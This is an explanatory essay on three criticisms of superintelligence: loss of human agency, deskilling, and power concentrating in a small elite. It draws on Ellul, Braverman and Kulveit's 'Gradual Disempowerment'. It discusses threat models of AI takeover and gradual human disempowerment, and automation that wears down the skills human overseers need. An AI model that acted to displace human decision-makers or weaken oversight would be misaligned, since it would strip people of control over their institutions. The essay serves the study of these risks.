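# Dehumanisation, deskilling and rule by a small elite: three criticisms of the path to superintelligence

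## What the three criticisms say

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies now name superintelligence as their goal. Much of the public argument concerns catastrophes, such as an accident, a weapon or a machine that seizes power. Other critics accept that the technology may work but object to what would then happen to people. They expect people to lose control of their own lives and become less capable, and society to divide between a small group that builds or owns the systems and everyone else.

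These critics have two routes in mind. Companies may keep making AI more capable until it surpasses us, or people may enhance themselves with technology such as genetic engineering and brain implants. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, lists the five routes Bostrom describes: AI, the emulation of a scanned brain on a computer, improved biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. In a question-and-answer session published by The Conversation as *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom called human enhancement perhaps the most attractive way to begin, because more competent people would then oversee the arrival of the machines. But Bostrom denied that enhanced people could keep up, arguing that the limits of machine hardware lie far beyond those of any biological cortex and that smarter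 people would build the machines sooner. If Bostrom is right, enhancement does little for anyone who fears falling behind AI, though it could still open a gap between people who have it and people who don't.

As of December 2026 nobody has built a superintelligence, but forecasters now expect one soon. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, dates the release to the same week that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI each posted a proof of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, five hours apart. Earlier that month, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR. It guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80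 per cent of the acceleration. Starting from that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The forecasting group Sentinel has revised its forecast to superhuman AI around 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical that AI that improves itself will advance this rapidly, but the essay came out in September, before METR's estimate.

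### Three claims that can come apart

One claim is that people will lose agency, which is the ability, individually or collectively, to form their own aims and to affect what happens by acting on them. This claim would be false if people in a world full of highly capable AI still chose their own aims and could still change decisions that affect them. Some critics add that institutions will come to treat people as less than persons, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

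The deskilling criticism is that people get worse at things they could once do, or never learn to do them in the first place. The test is how well a person does a task without AI. An accountant who works faster with AI, and just as well as before without it, has not lost any skill.

The criticism about rule by a small elite is that a small group will end up with most of the income or most of the political control. One relevant measure is the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. The claim would be false if ownership and political control stayed widely spread, whatever happened to particular jobs.

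Each of the three criticisms can hold while the other two fail. A driver who has followed spoken directions for ten years may no longer be able to cross town without them. The driver has lost a skill but still decides where to go, and nobody rules over anybody as a result. The members of a savings cooperative, all of equal standing, may vote to let an AI system settle every loan application with no appeal. An applicant whom the system turns down can do nothing about it but is as capable as before, and no elite has gained. If three firms own the machines that do most of a country's work, nearly all income could go to their shareholders while everyone else lives on a public allowance, plays music, runs the town councils and is as skilled as ever.

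The example of the three firms is the least clear-cut, because the rest of the country also loses agency if the shareholders go on to buy elections. But that further step needs its own argument. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of routes to catastrophe, concentration of power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. A critic has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

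Specialists who rank the risks of AI also treat these worries separately. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and showed them one another's reasoning. Overreliance on AI, loss of human agency and centralisation of power were separate entries on a list of 24 risks. Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, and the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from it by 2030 at 18 per cent if nobody adds new safeguards. Overreliance ranked twentieth for severity but eighth among the risks that most concerned the experts. These results are averaged opinions. The severity scale measured harms such as deaths, financial losses and damage to institutions, so a slow loss of skill would probably score low however much it mattered. The categories also overlap, because the entry for loss of agency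 includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", which is a loss of ability.

None of the three claims needs AI to malfunction. The driver's directions may have been right every time, and the cooperative's system may have judged every loan correctly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that surveillance, prediction and persuasion can increase the influence of whoever controls them. This can happen while the technology does exactly what its operators intend. These criticisms therefore differ from fears of accidents or of AI taking over, although the same people often hold both. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment and losses of freedom and dignity alongside possible extinction. It calls for a ban on development until there is strong public support and a broad scientific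 consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably". A superintelligence could meet that scientific standard and still bear out all three criticisms, because some person or group would control it.

### Three senses of dehumanisation

Dehumanisation means treating people, or coming to see them, as less than full persons, for example as tools, data or parts of a machine. Critics of AI also stretch the word to cover the loss of capacities we think of as distinctively human and the loss of collective influence.

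The most useful account of treating people as things comes from psychology. *Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006) distinguishes two forms by what each denies people. The first likens them to animals, denying them the civility, self-control, moral sense and higher reasoning that supposedly separate humans from other species. It is associated with disgust and contempt, and places its targets lower on a scale. The second likens people to machines, denying them the warmth, emotion, curiosity and will of their own that we take to be human nature. This form is associated with indifference and makes people seem distant and interchangeable. Haslam gives technology and medicine as its typical settings.

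Some experiments support keeping the two apart. In three studies, Haslam and co-workers asked participants to rate how far personality traits were unique to humans and how far they were part of human nature. The two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In a test of implicit associations, participants linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with automata. So people can liken others to machines without hating them, even when those others have high standing.

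Critics of AI nearly always have the machine comparison in mind. Haslam connects it with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ways to objectify people, which includes treating someone as a tool, as interchangeable with others of the same type, as lacking self-determination, and as having no feelings that count. A warehouse that lets software swap one worker for another regardless of who they are fits at least the first two descriptions. But Haslam's theory is about how people perceive one another, so the charge of dehumanisation properly applies to the managers who run the warehouse this way.

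The complaint about lost capacities is different because it doesn't require anyone to think less of the people concerned. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes people who let a far more intelligent machine choose their dinner, their partner, their job and their vote, and become "happy slaves" to it. This could happen even in a society where everyone treats everyone else with perfect respect. Haslam's scheme doesn't fit this complaint neatly either. In that scheme, reasoning and judgement are among the traits denied to people who are likened to animals, yet critics who fear that people will lose these abilities tend to warn that humans are turning into machines.

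The loss of collective influence is called gradual disempowerment. Humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation in them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the idea, contrasts older scenarios of sudden takeover with this drift, in which institutions gradually stop serving human interests. Each individual might be treated kindly throughout, so it is clearer to keep the word "dehumanisation" for treating people as things. The loss of collective influence then belongs with agency, as does the loss of the capacity to choose for oneself. The loss of other capacities belongs with ability.

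### Losing a skill, and never having had it

Deskilling can mean that a person loses an ability or that a job is redesigned to need less skill. Harry Braverman made the second sense central to the study of work in the 1970s. A bakery that installs pre-programmed ovens deskills the job immediately, although its bakers know as much as before. A radiologist who relies on AI for years may become worse at spotting tumours, even if the job description still requires that skill. Job descriptions and wages are evidence of whether a job has been deskilled, but finding out whether a person has lost an ability requires testing them without the tool.

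Never-skilling is a person's failure to develop an ability because a machine does the work that would have taught it to them. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that this can happen at any age, not only to trainees, because a senior doctor is still a beginner with a disease they have never seen before. Greengrass also proposes, as a hypothesis to be tested, that doctors may most want help with the unfamiliar and ambiguous cases that would teach them the most.

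A single unassisted test may not distinguish a doctor who has lost a skill from one who never had it, since both fail. Greengrass predicts that retraining will show the difference, because a doctor should regain a skill weakened by disuse faster than another doctor learns it for the first time. Doctors may also be mis-skilled, meaning that they absorb the system's mistakes and repeat them in later cases.

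All three criticisms begin with cognitive offloading, which is handing part of a mental task to something outside the head, such as paper, a map or an AI system. People have always done this, and it is not in itself a loss, but much depends on which part they hand over. Greengrass distinguishes handing over a step in the reasoning, such as recalling or ranking possible diagnoses, from handing over the judgement of whether the reasoning is good enough. A doctor who hands over only the recall can still catch a bad answer.

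### Rule by experts and rule by owners

A technocratic elite is a small group that rules or makes decisions because of its technical expertise. James Burnham's managers and Michael Young's meritocrats are mid-twentieth-century versions of the idea. A group that rules because it owns the technology is different, though founders of AI companies may belong to both. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about a risk that combined the two, covering groups with "access to or ownership of" powerful systems.

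Experts hold power for as long as others need their knowledge. The milestone that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best researchers without it. AI researchers would then no longer be an elite by virtue of their expertise, but shareholders would keep their power. The two kinds of rule should also affect the labour share differently. Rule by experts could make a country far more unequal without lowering the labour share, because an engineer's enormous salary counts as labour income, whereas rule by owners of automated production should lower it.

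### How critics join the three

The three criticisms are separable, but many critics think the problems reinforce one another. On this view, people who rely on AI lose skill, which makes them worse at checking what the systems do and at objecting to it. Control then passes to those who run the systems. An anonymous participant in the survey by Saeri and colleagues described a hypothetical scenario that includes nearly the whole chain, in which people hand more and more decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, their critical thinking gets worse, and the owners gain influence.

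*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the fullest case for the early links. AI agents are systems that carry out many steps by themselves while a person supervises and approves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of these systems wears down the capacities that supervision requires, even though regulators and companies treat the supervisor as the safeguard. They build on what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does unaided, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when it fails. Greengrass concludes that a doctor may keep the formal authority to overrule the machine but lose the skill needed to use that authority well.

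Mitchell and colleagues argue a position from a review of other people's studies, and some of their material concerns attention rather than lost skill. Users who face one approval request after another stop reading them, and a tired expert who clicks "approve" may have lost no skill. Similarly, Greengrass describes a study in which eye doctors used a chatbot on hard cases and became more confident even where they had abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Reliance can therefore weaken checking immediately, without first reducing ability. Control can also shift without any loss of individual skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that competition pushes organisations to automate hiring, lending and diagnosis, and people then lose the human decision-makers inside those institutions who might have taken their side.

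The last link is the weakest, because people can lose the ability to check a system without anyone in particular gaining the power they lost. Whether someone does gain it depends on who owns the system, how many competitors it has and what the law allows, and neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Greengrass tries to show that someone would. Both also think that better design can break the chain early, for instance by asking doctors to commit to their own diagnosis before they see the machine's. Someone who gives each of the three links a 70% chance of holding, assuming the one before it holds, should give the whole chain about a 34% chance.

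## The case that advanced technology takes away human agency

The idea that technology could take away people's agency is older than AI. In the decades after the Second World War, several European thinkers argued that people could lose control of their own aims even if every machine worked properly and no tyrant was in charge. Religious and philosophical critics have since objected on grounds of dignity, and in 2025 a group of AI researchers turned the worry into a prediction about institutions.

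### Efficiency as the rule for every choice

In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1954) defined his subject, "technique", as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. Machines are the most obvious example, but an office filing system, an advertising campaign and an athlete's training plan are also techniques, since in each case somebody has looked for the method that achieves the most with the least effort.

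Ellul thought that the search for the most efficient method gradually takes the place of choice. Suppose a hospital tries two ways of scheduling operations, and one lets surgeons treat 8 per cent more patients. The manager could keep the slower method because the nurses prefer it, but would have to justify that to a board that can see the 8 per cent, and nobody has a figure for the nurses' preference. The manager therefore adopts the faster method. On Ellul's account, the manager hasn't really chosen it, only recorded which method scored higher. His own example is an operation that surgeons could not perform before and now can, where nobody asks whether to have such operations at all.

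The process feeds itself because each technique creates problems that require another. Cars produce traffic, which needs signals, licences, insurance and police, and a town that has all of these can't easily decide to do without cars. John Wilkinson, who translated *The Technological Society*, writes in an introduction to it that the means of living have become so enormous that people can no longer use them as means and must adapt to them instead. He expects the inhabitants of such a society to have everything they ever wanted except freedom. AI fits this description well. If a retailer's competitors let software set prices, pick suppliers and screen applicants, the retailer can refuse to do the same only if it accepts worse results.

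Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher, made a related claim in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). The hospital manager could still see that the nurses had a case, but Marcuse held that people in advanced industrial societies come to regard as reasonable only what helps the existing system run, so objections to the system as a whole start to sound vague or irrational. He gives the example of a study of complaints at the Hawthorne works, an American factory. A worker said that wages were too low. The researchers considered this too vague, interviewed him, and restated his complaint to say that his present earnings did not cover his bills because his wife was ill. The new version is more precise, and a personnel department can act on it, but it leaves out the worker's complaint about wages in general.

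If Marcuse is right, people can be free to pursue any aim they like and still have lost some agency, because certain aims no longer occur to them or seem silly when they do. This is hard to test, because Marcuse would expect a survey to find people content with their choices.

Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher who studied under Marcuse, accepts part of this diagnosis. In *Subversive Rationalization* (1992), he wrote that corporate and military leaders, physicians and engineers have far more say than voters over how cities grow and what happens to people as employees and patients. But he denied that efficiency dictates what they do. In nineteenth-century Britain, factory owners said that industry required child labour and long hours and that regulation would ruin it. Parliament regulated anyway, industry carried on with methods that suited adults, and later generations would have thought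 child labour inefficient as well as cruel. What counts as efficient therefore depends partly on whom people have already decided the technology is for. Feenberg's later essay *Critical Constructivism* draws on sociologists of technology who found that engineers can usually choose among several workable designs with different effects on society, and that many groups try to influence the choice.

On this view, Ellul mistook social choices for fate. He would have rejected the charge, with some justification. He describes the ancient Greeks as deliberately limiting technique to modest means that met material needs, because they prized self-control. In a 1964 foreword, he called the technological phenomenon the most dangerous form of determinism in the modern world, but thought that people could transcend it by an act of freedom, beginning with becoming aware of it. He admitted that he did not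 yet know how to do this. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* recalls a conference whose editor wrote that reason must take control of technology. Ellul, who sent a long essay instead of attending, doubted that this was still possible, and the participants argued about it.

Ellul concedes a good deal to Feenberg with the Greek example, since a society that limited technique once could presumably do so again. He can still argue that limiting it has become harder, but he offers little way to measure how much. He says nobody can give a true account of the total effect of existing techniques, and he doesn't attempt one. In the case of the factory reforms, Parliament could overrule the mill owners because inspectors could enter the buildings, workers could strike and politicians had reason to care what the public thought. Feenberg's optimism depends on people outside company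 management having this kind of leverage. A more definite question, which Ellul and Marcuse didn't ask, is whether those people will still have it once AI does most of the work.

### Dignity and the question of who decides

Pope Leo XIV's objection would apply even if people kept their leverage. He signed an encyclical, a formal teaching letter, on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour. The Vatican's notice of the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence".

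The encyclical criticises the "technocratic paradigm", a phrase Pope Francis made familiar in *Laudato si'* (2015) for the habit of approaching everything, including people, as material to master and use. This sounds much like Ellul, but Francis added that powerful groups shape the technology to suit their own interests. Leo objects in particular to seeing people as projects to optimise. In Catholic teaching, a person has dignity simply by existing, so neither improvement nor failure can change it. A parent or employer who sees someone mainly as a set of figures to raise has misunderstood what a person is, even if the figures improve. Treating people this way comes close to the mechanical form of dehumanisation that Haslam described, except that people can also do it to themselves.

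Even without a religious premise, one can object that making an AI system more moral may not be enough if a few people decide what its morality is. If a company's AI system settled custody disputes more wisely than any judge, the parents still couldn't vote out or argue with the people who wrote its standards. The philosopher Philip Pettit has made a similar point about a slave with a kind master. Nobody mistreats the slave, but the slave is still unfree, because the master could have a change of heart tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. Improving the AI system's morals likewise wouldn't give the parents any power over the people who set its standards.

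People already live under many rules written by a small group, including most national constitutions. They can tolerate this because they can amend the rules. The argument therefore applies to standards that nobody outside the company can revise, and a company that let an elected body change its standards would largely answer it. Some philosophers also distrust the word "dignity". Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that in medical ethics it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. She may be right, but the parents in the custody case could still complain, without using the word, that they have no say.

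In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a different problem, about parents who genetically enhance their children. A girl whose parents push her into piano lessons can argue, quit, and decide years later what she thinks of it. She could not answer back in these ways if her parents had selected genes for musical talent. Habermas feared that she might not be able to see herself as the sole author of her own life, or as the equal of those who designed her. He accepted genetic treatment for serious diseases because he thought we can assume the patient would have agreed.

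It isn't obvious, though, why genes that parents chose should trouble someone more than genes that came by chance. Nobody chooses their own genes, and a gifted pianist is still free to become a plumber. Habermas could reply that chosen genes reflect the parents' plans for their child, while genes that came by chance reflect nobody's plans. How much a designed person would mind is partly a question of psychology, and the first children born from edited embryos, in China in 2018, are still too young to tell us. His argument also doesn't apply to adults who decide to have a brain implant, because they are choosing the change for themselves.

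In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights rest on something all humans share, which he called "Factor X" and declined to identify with any single trait such as reason, language or feeling. He worried that if biotechnological enhancement changes some people enough, they may claim more rights than everyone else, and the rest will have lost their grounds for objecting. But humans already differ greatly in intelligence and temperament, and many countries extended equal rights without first agreeing on what Factor X was. Bostrom has replied that enhanced people could have dignity too. Fukuyama is mainly predicting how people would treat one another, so his argument supports a fear of dehumanisation more directly than a fear of lost agency.

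### Institutions that no longer need people

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which puts the worry in a form that evidence can bear on. They argue that a series of modest improvements in AI would be enough. In outline, the argument has five premises:

1. States, companies and cultures have served ordinary people partly because they needed people's work, taxes, consent and attention.
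2. AI will supply most of what they needed from people, and do it better or more cheaply.
3. Competition punishes those who keep people in roles that AI could fill better.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
5. By the time people want their influence back, they will have no realistic way to regain it.

All five are empirical claims, the first about history and the others about the future. Calling the outcome a catastrophe also requires a value judgement, because people might live comfortably throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a future as permanent disempowerment if humans have lost their influence over its direction and cannot regain it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous.

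In a hypothetical country, the government collects 100 billion a year in taxes. Of this, 60 billion comes from wages, 25 billion from purchases, which people mostly pay for out of their wages, and 15 billion from company profits. Over fifteen years, AI takes over most paid work. Profits rise sharply, and the government sensibly raises the tax on them. It now collects 200 billion a year, including 170 billion from the companies that run the AI, and pays every citizen a generous allowance.

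So far people have more money than before and the same vote, but the finance minister has fewer reasons to care what they think. When the state relied on taxing wages, a general strike could cost the treasury some 230 million a day, and now it would cost very little. A new school used to pay for part of itself, because educated workers earned more and paid more tax, but now it is only an expense. The treasury also used to rely on millions of people to declare their incomes more or less honestly, which they do more readily under a government they think fair. Now it needs the cooperation of perhaps a dozen companies, any of which can threaten to move its data centres abroad.

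The minister still faces elections and courts, and may be a decent person who wants to help, but the government no longer runs short of money when it alienates the public. Suppose that in a bad year the companies ask for a tax cut, and the easiest way to pay for it is to reduce the allowance. Citizens can vote against the government, and that may be enough. It is less likely to be if the companies also run the services where people get their news, and if the officials who draft the options depend on the companies' systems. Losses of human agency in the economy, culture and the state could therefore make one another worse.

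*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens (small units of text) that AI models process, compares such a country to rentier states, which live on income such as oil money instead of their citizens' labour. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to do so. But a successful token tax would itself make the state more dependent on AI for its revenue. The paper also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are prosperous and whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and services. Saudis still have no vote on who governs the country. This supports the argument about agency better than poverty would, because it shows that people can live well on a state's money without controlling the state.

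Political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to authoritarian rule. Michael Ross found in 2001 that states rich in oil tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, and reported in 2011 that growing resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered that the effect appears only from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil from foreign companies and began to keep more of the money. Norway was a settled democracy before it found large reserves in 1969 and has remained one. Oil money seems to help autocrats stay in power more reliably than it turns democracies into autocracies, which is somewhat reassuring for countries that are democratic when the AI profits arrive. But every oil state has needed human soldiers, police and clerks, and a state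 with highly capable AI might not need them.

The historical premise is plausible but hard to establish. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, describes how industrialisation brought workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike, while states came to depend on mass taxation and on citizens' willingness to make sacrifices in war. It also says that there is no single accepted theory of which of these developments caused democracy. In addition, states already serve retired people without needing their labour, and pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich democracies. Pensioners vote, and their children would be angry to see them destitute. If that is enough to protect a fifth of the population, it might protect more people. A defender of the argument would reply that states have still needed the labour of the pensioners'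 children.

The evidence that competition pushes people out is strongest in war. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a government in an arms race may look irresponsible if it doesn't adopt superior AI, and operations then become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully. A crew that takes twenty seconds to approve each shot cannot stop missiles that arrive in ten. Most organisations face nothing like this pressure. A town council that keeps its human planning officers may take longer over planning applications, but the delay doesn't threaten the town's survival. Companies face pressure somewhere in between, which may at first favour people who use AI over people who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), mainly a study of conversations with chatbots, expects workers to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete directly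 with autonomous systems.

### Would people notice, and could they act?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes much the same objection to Kulveit and colleagues that Feenberg made to Ellul. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he complains that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and that hardly anyone in it organises as society slides towards powerlessness. Workers have organised against new technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks that today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise, since many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects regions to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able than the United States to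 absorb job losses.

Not all of these examples help Jedlička's case. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios needed scripts, and a strike would not worry a studio that could get equally good scripts without writers. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early. Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened, as in a bank run, so the approach of very powerful AI could set off a political upheaval while workers still have something to withhold.

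In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that some humans would remain in charge. If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. Heads of state and of AI companies would keep their formal powers, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control. There are only a few leading countries and companies, so they should be able to reach an agreement. All this assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. On that assumption, Davidson's rough guess, after a couple of days' work on the question, is that the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

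Kulveit answers part of this in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, which imagines that everyone has a personal AI system loyal to them, but that states and corporations can afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but they are human and a clever opponent can outwit them. A cheap personal system would probably lose to the best that a corporation can buy. Corporate systems could also share information and work together easily, while millions of personal ones would serve people who want different things. Kulveit still thinks that personal AI would help somewhat, but concludes that people also need a state committed to empowering them. He admits that researchers lack a theory of how unequal AI power affects the bargains people can reach, so it is hard to say how much a personal system would achieve.

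Formal power may not protect the leaders either. British officials act in the King's name, but he decides almost nothing they do. A minister who signs whatever AI systems draft could end up in the same position. The comparison is imperfect, however, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and James II fled the country. Their successors knew what would happen if they tried to rule alone. If control passes from ministers to machines in a similar way, it will look more like a conventional AI takeover than a gradual loss that goes unnoticed.

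Ordinary citizens would keep their legal powers too, and AI could make these easier to use. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI as adding to the power of whoever uses it, for good or ill. Its hopeful examples include Make.org, which runs large digital consultations in Europe, and the Scottish Parliament, which is funding open tools for public deliberation. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) looks at votes that citizens start, such as by petition. These should become cheaper and more frequent because AI can draft the law and mobilise supporters. But AI can also flood the campaign with synthetic content and personalised persuasion, so people might vote more often with less discussion beforehand.

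*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that free elections have long coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and influence and do nothing to reverse them, so we shouldn't expect them to restrain AI companies. This goes too far, since elected governments built the welfare state and still redistribute a large part of national income. But they did so while they needed workers and soldiers. Nobody yet knows how much of this was due to the vote and how much to that need, so we can't be sure elections would still reduce inequality if governments no longer needed people's work or military service.

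Davidson and Kulveit disagree more about what would happen to those at the top than about what would happen to most people. Davidson accepts that states may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, an argument that others call the intelligence curse, and that power could gather among a few owners, executives and officials even if none of them set out to seize it. Whether that group would keep control of the machines matters greatly for the future of humanity, but it matters less to a bus driver with no shares, who would have lost influence either way. So the criticism about agency could be right about nearly everyone even if a few people remain in charge.

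Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI would be bad, because people are selfish and often incompetent, and a better decision-maker might give them more of what they want. The custody case gives one reason to hesitate: people could get what they want and still have no say in the standards by which the system decides. But people already delegate many decisions to doctors, pilots and members of parliament. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats delegation as an existential concern only when people permanently lose the means to revise it. Davidson expects a gradual process to leave time for people to notice and respond. In the country that lives on AI profits, however, people might receive their allowance every month for twenty years, and few would have much reason to check whether they could still defend it until somebody proposed to cut it.

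## The case that advanced technology makes people less capable

People could become less capable even if they kept all their influence over the state. Critics give two reasons to expect this. First, employers may divide up work so that most jobs need little skill, a worry that goes back to the eighteenth century. Second, skills fade when people don't use them, so a machine that handles routine work may leave its users helpless when it fails. Evidence that jobs require less skill does little to show that people are losing skills through disuse, and vice versa.

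### Splitting up the job

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith admired the division of labour but worried about its effect on workers. In his pin factory, one man draws out the wire, another straightens it and a third cuts it. Splitting the job into about eighteen operations lets them make far more pins than if each man made whole ones. But Smith thought that ordinary work forms most people's minds, and that someone who spends a lifetime on one or two simple operations never meets a difficulty and so loses the habit of looking for ways around one. He wrote that such a person becomes about "as stupid and ignorant" as a human being can be, and cannot judge the country's interests or even many duties of private life. Smith expected this to happen to most of the population unless the government took pains to prevent it, and he wanted the state to help pay for schools.

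The online series Liberty Matters (2026) compares this with an earlier passage in which Smith credits ordinary workmen with many inventions. A boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on a steam engine noticed that a piece of string could do it for him, which left him free to play. The two passages are compatible, since the boy had nothing left to invent once the string did his job, but Smith had no way to measure which effect was stronger. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler followed several hundred American men from 1964 to 1974. They found that complex work made the men more flexible thinkers, which supports Smith, although the men's initial flexibility mattered far more.

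In 1832 Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, gave a reason for dividing labour that Adam Smith had missed. Suppose a job takes two hours of skilled work and six hours of simple work. If a skilled worker does all of it at 30 an hour, the employer pays 240. If the skilled worker does only the two skilled hours, and people who earn 10 an hour do the other six, the employer pays 120. The employer saves money even if nobody works faster, because he no longer pays for skill during hours that don't need it.

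Babbage calculated this for pin-making. A boy who helped make the heads earned fourpence-halfpenny a day, while the man who tinned the pins earned six shillings, sixteen times as much. If the employer had paid the top rate at every stage, the labour in a pound of pins would have cost about 46 pence instead of 13. Babbage thought the principle applied equally to mental work. His example was a set of mathematical tables that the French government commissioned in the 1790s. A few eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, and dozens of people who could do little more than add and subtract filled in the numbers.

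We can't tell from the arithmetic which hours a machine will take, because the job costs about 60 whether software does the six simple hours or the two skilled ones for almost nothing. If it does the simple hours, all the remaining work is skilled, but beginners may have learned the trade by doing the simple work. If it does the skilled hours, only simple work is left.

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, made Babbage's principle the basis of a general theory of work. He pointed out that craftsmen divide up their own work too. A tinsmith with a large order of funnels will cut out all the pieces, then roll them all, then solder them all to save time, but the tinsmith still knows how to make a funnel. A worker becomes a lifelong solderer of funnels only when an employer gives each step to a different person.

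Braverman found the clearest statement of the employer's side in the writings of Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management". Machinists in the 1880s relied on their own experience to decide such things as a lathe's speed, the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool. Taylor identified twelve of these variables and spent twenty-six years testing them. He ran at least 30,000 tests, cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel, and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination. His machinists then had to follow instructions. Braverman described this as the separation of conception from execution, in which managers collect the workers' knowledge, move all the planning into an office, and use that knowledge to dictate each step. Taylor wrote openly that his system would not reach its full potential until nearly all the machines had operators "of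 smaller calibre and attainments, and who are therefore cheaper".

An insurer could do much the same today by recording how its best claims handlers reach decisions, training an AI model on the records, and telling new recruits to follow the model's advice. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* defends the book as the starting point for analysing automation by AI. It criticises how owners use machines and argues that workers should use science for their own purposes.

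### Did jobs lose their skill?

Many labour sociologists replied that Braverman had the overall trend backwards. *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* (Adler, 2004) compares American occupations across the twentieth century. Machine operatives and labourers outside farming fell from 26 to 12 per cent of the workforce, while professional and technical workers rose from 4 to 16 per cent. The share of seventeen-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6 per cent in 1900 to more than 80 per cent by the century's end. Adler reports that researchers who used independent ratings of what jobs require nearly always found a modest rise in skill.

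Braverman anticipated some of this. He argued that official statistics leave out how much a farmer has to know and count people as semi-skilled merely for tending a machine, and that schools serve partly to keep unemployed teenagers off the streets. Adler grants that these points have some force. But employers kept paying more for educated workers even as their number grew enormously, which is hard to explain if their jobs made no use of their education.

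A country's average skill level can also rise while particular trades lose skill. If a country trains a million engineers and makes its machinists work from instruction cards, the average may go up, but the machinists have still lost what Braverman said they lost. Vidal, in *The forces of production, lean production and management*, criticises Braverman's theory but accepts that the research it inspired has documented widespread deskilling. The thesis describes what happened to many crafts well, but it is weak as a general law about work.

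British surveys that ask workers about their own jobs give mixed results. Davies, Felstead and colleagues report in *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?* that 46 per cent of workers in 2024 would have needed a graduate-level qualification to get their current job, up from 20 per cent in 1986, though employers may ask for degrees partly because so many applicants now have them. The share of workers who had more than six months' training for their type of work rose from 32 per cent in 1986 to 41 per cent in 2006, but had fallen to 33 per cent by 2024.

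The same survey asked employees how much say they had over how hard they worked, which tasks they did, how they did them and to what standard. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, reports that the share with significant discretion fell from 44 per cent in 2012 to 34 per cent in 2024. British workers need better qualifications than before but decide less for themselves. The surveys don't establish whether technology is the reason.

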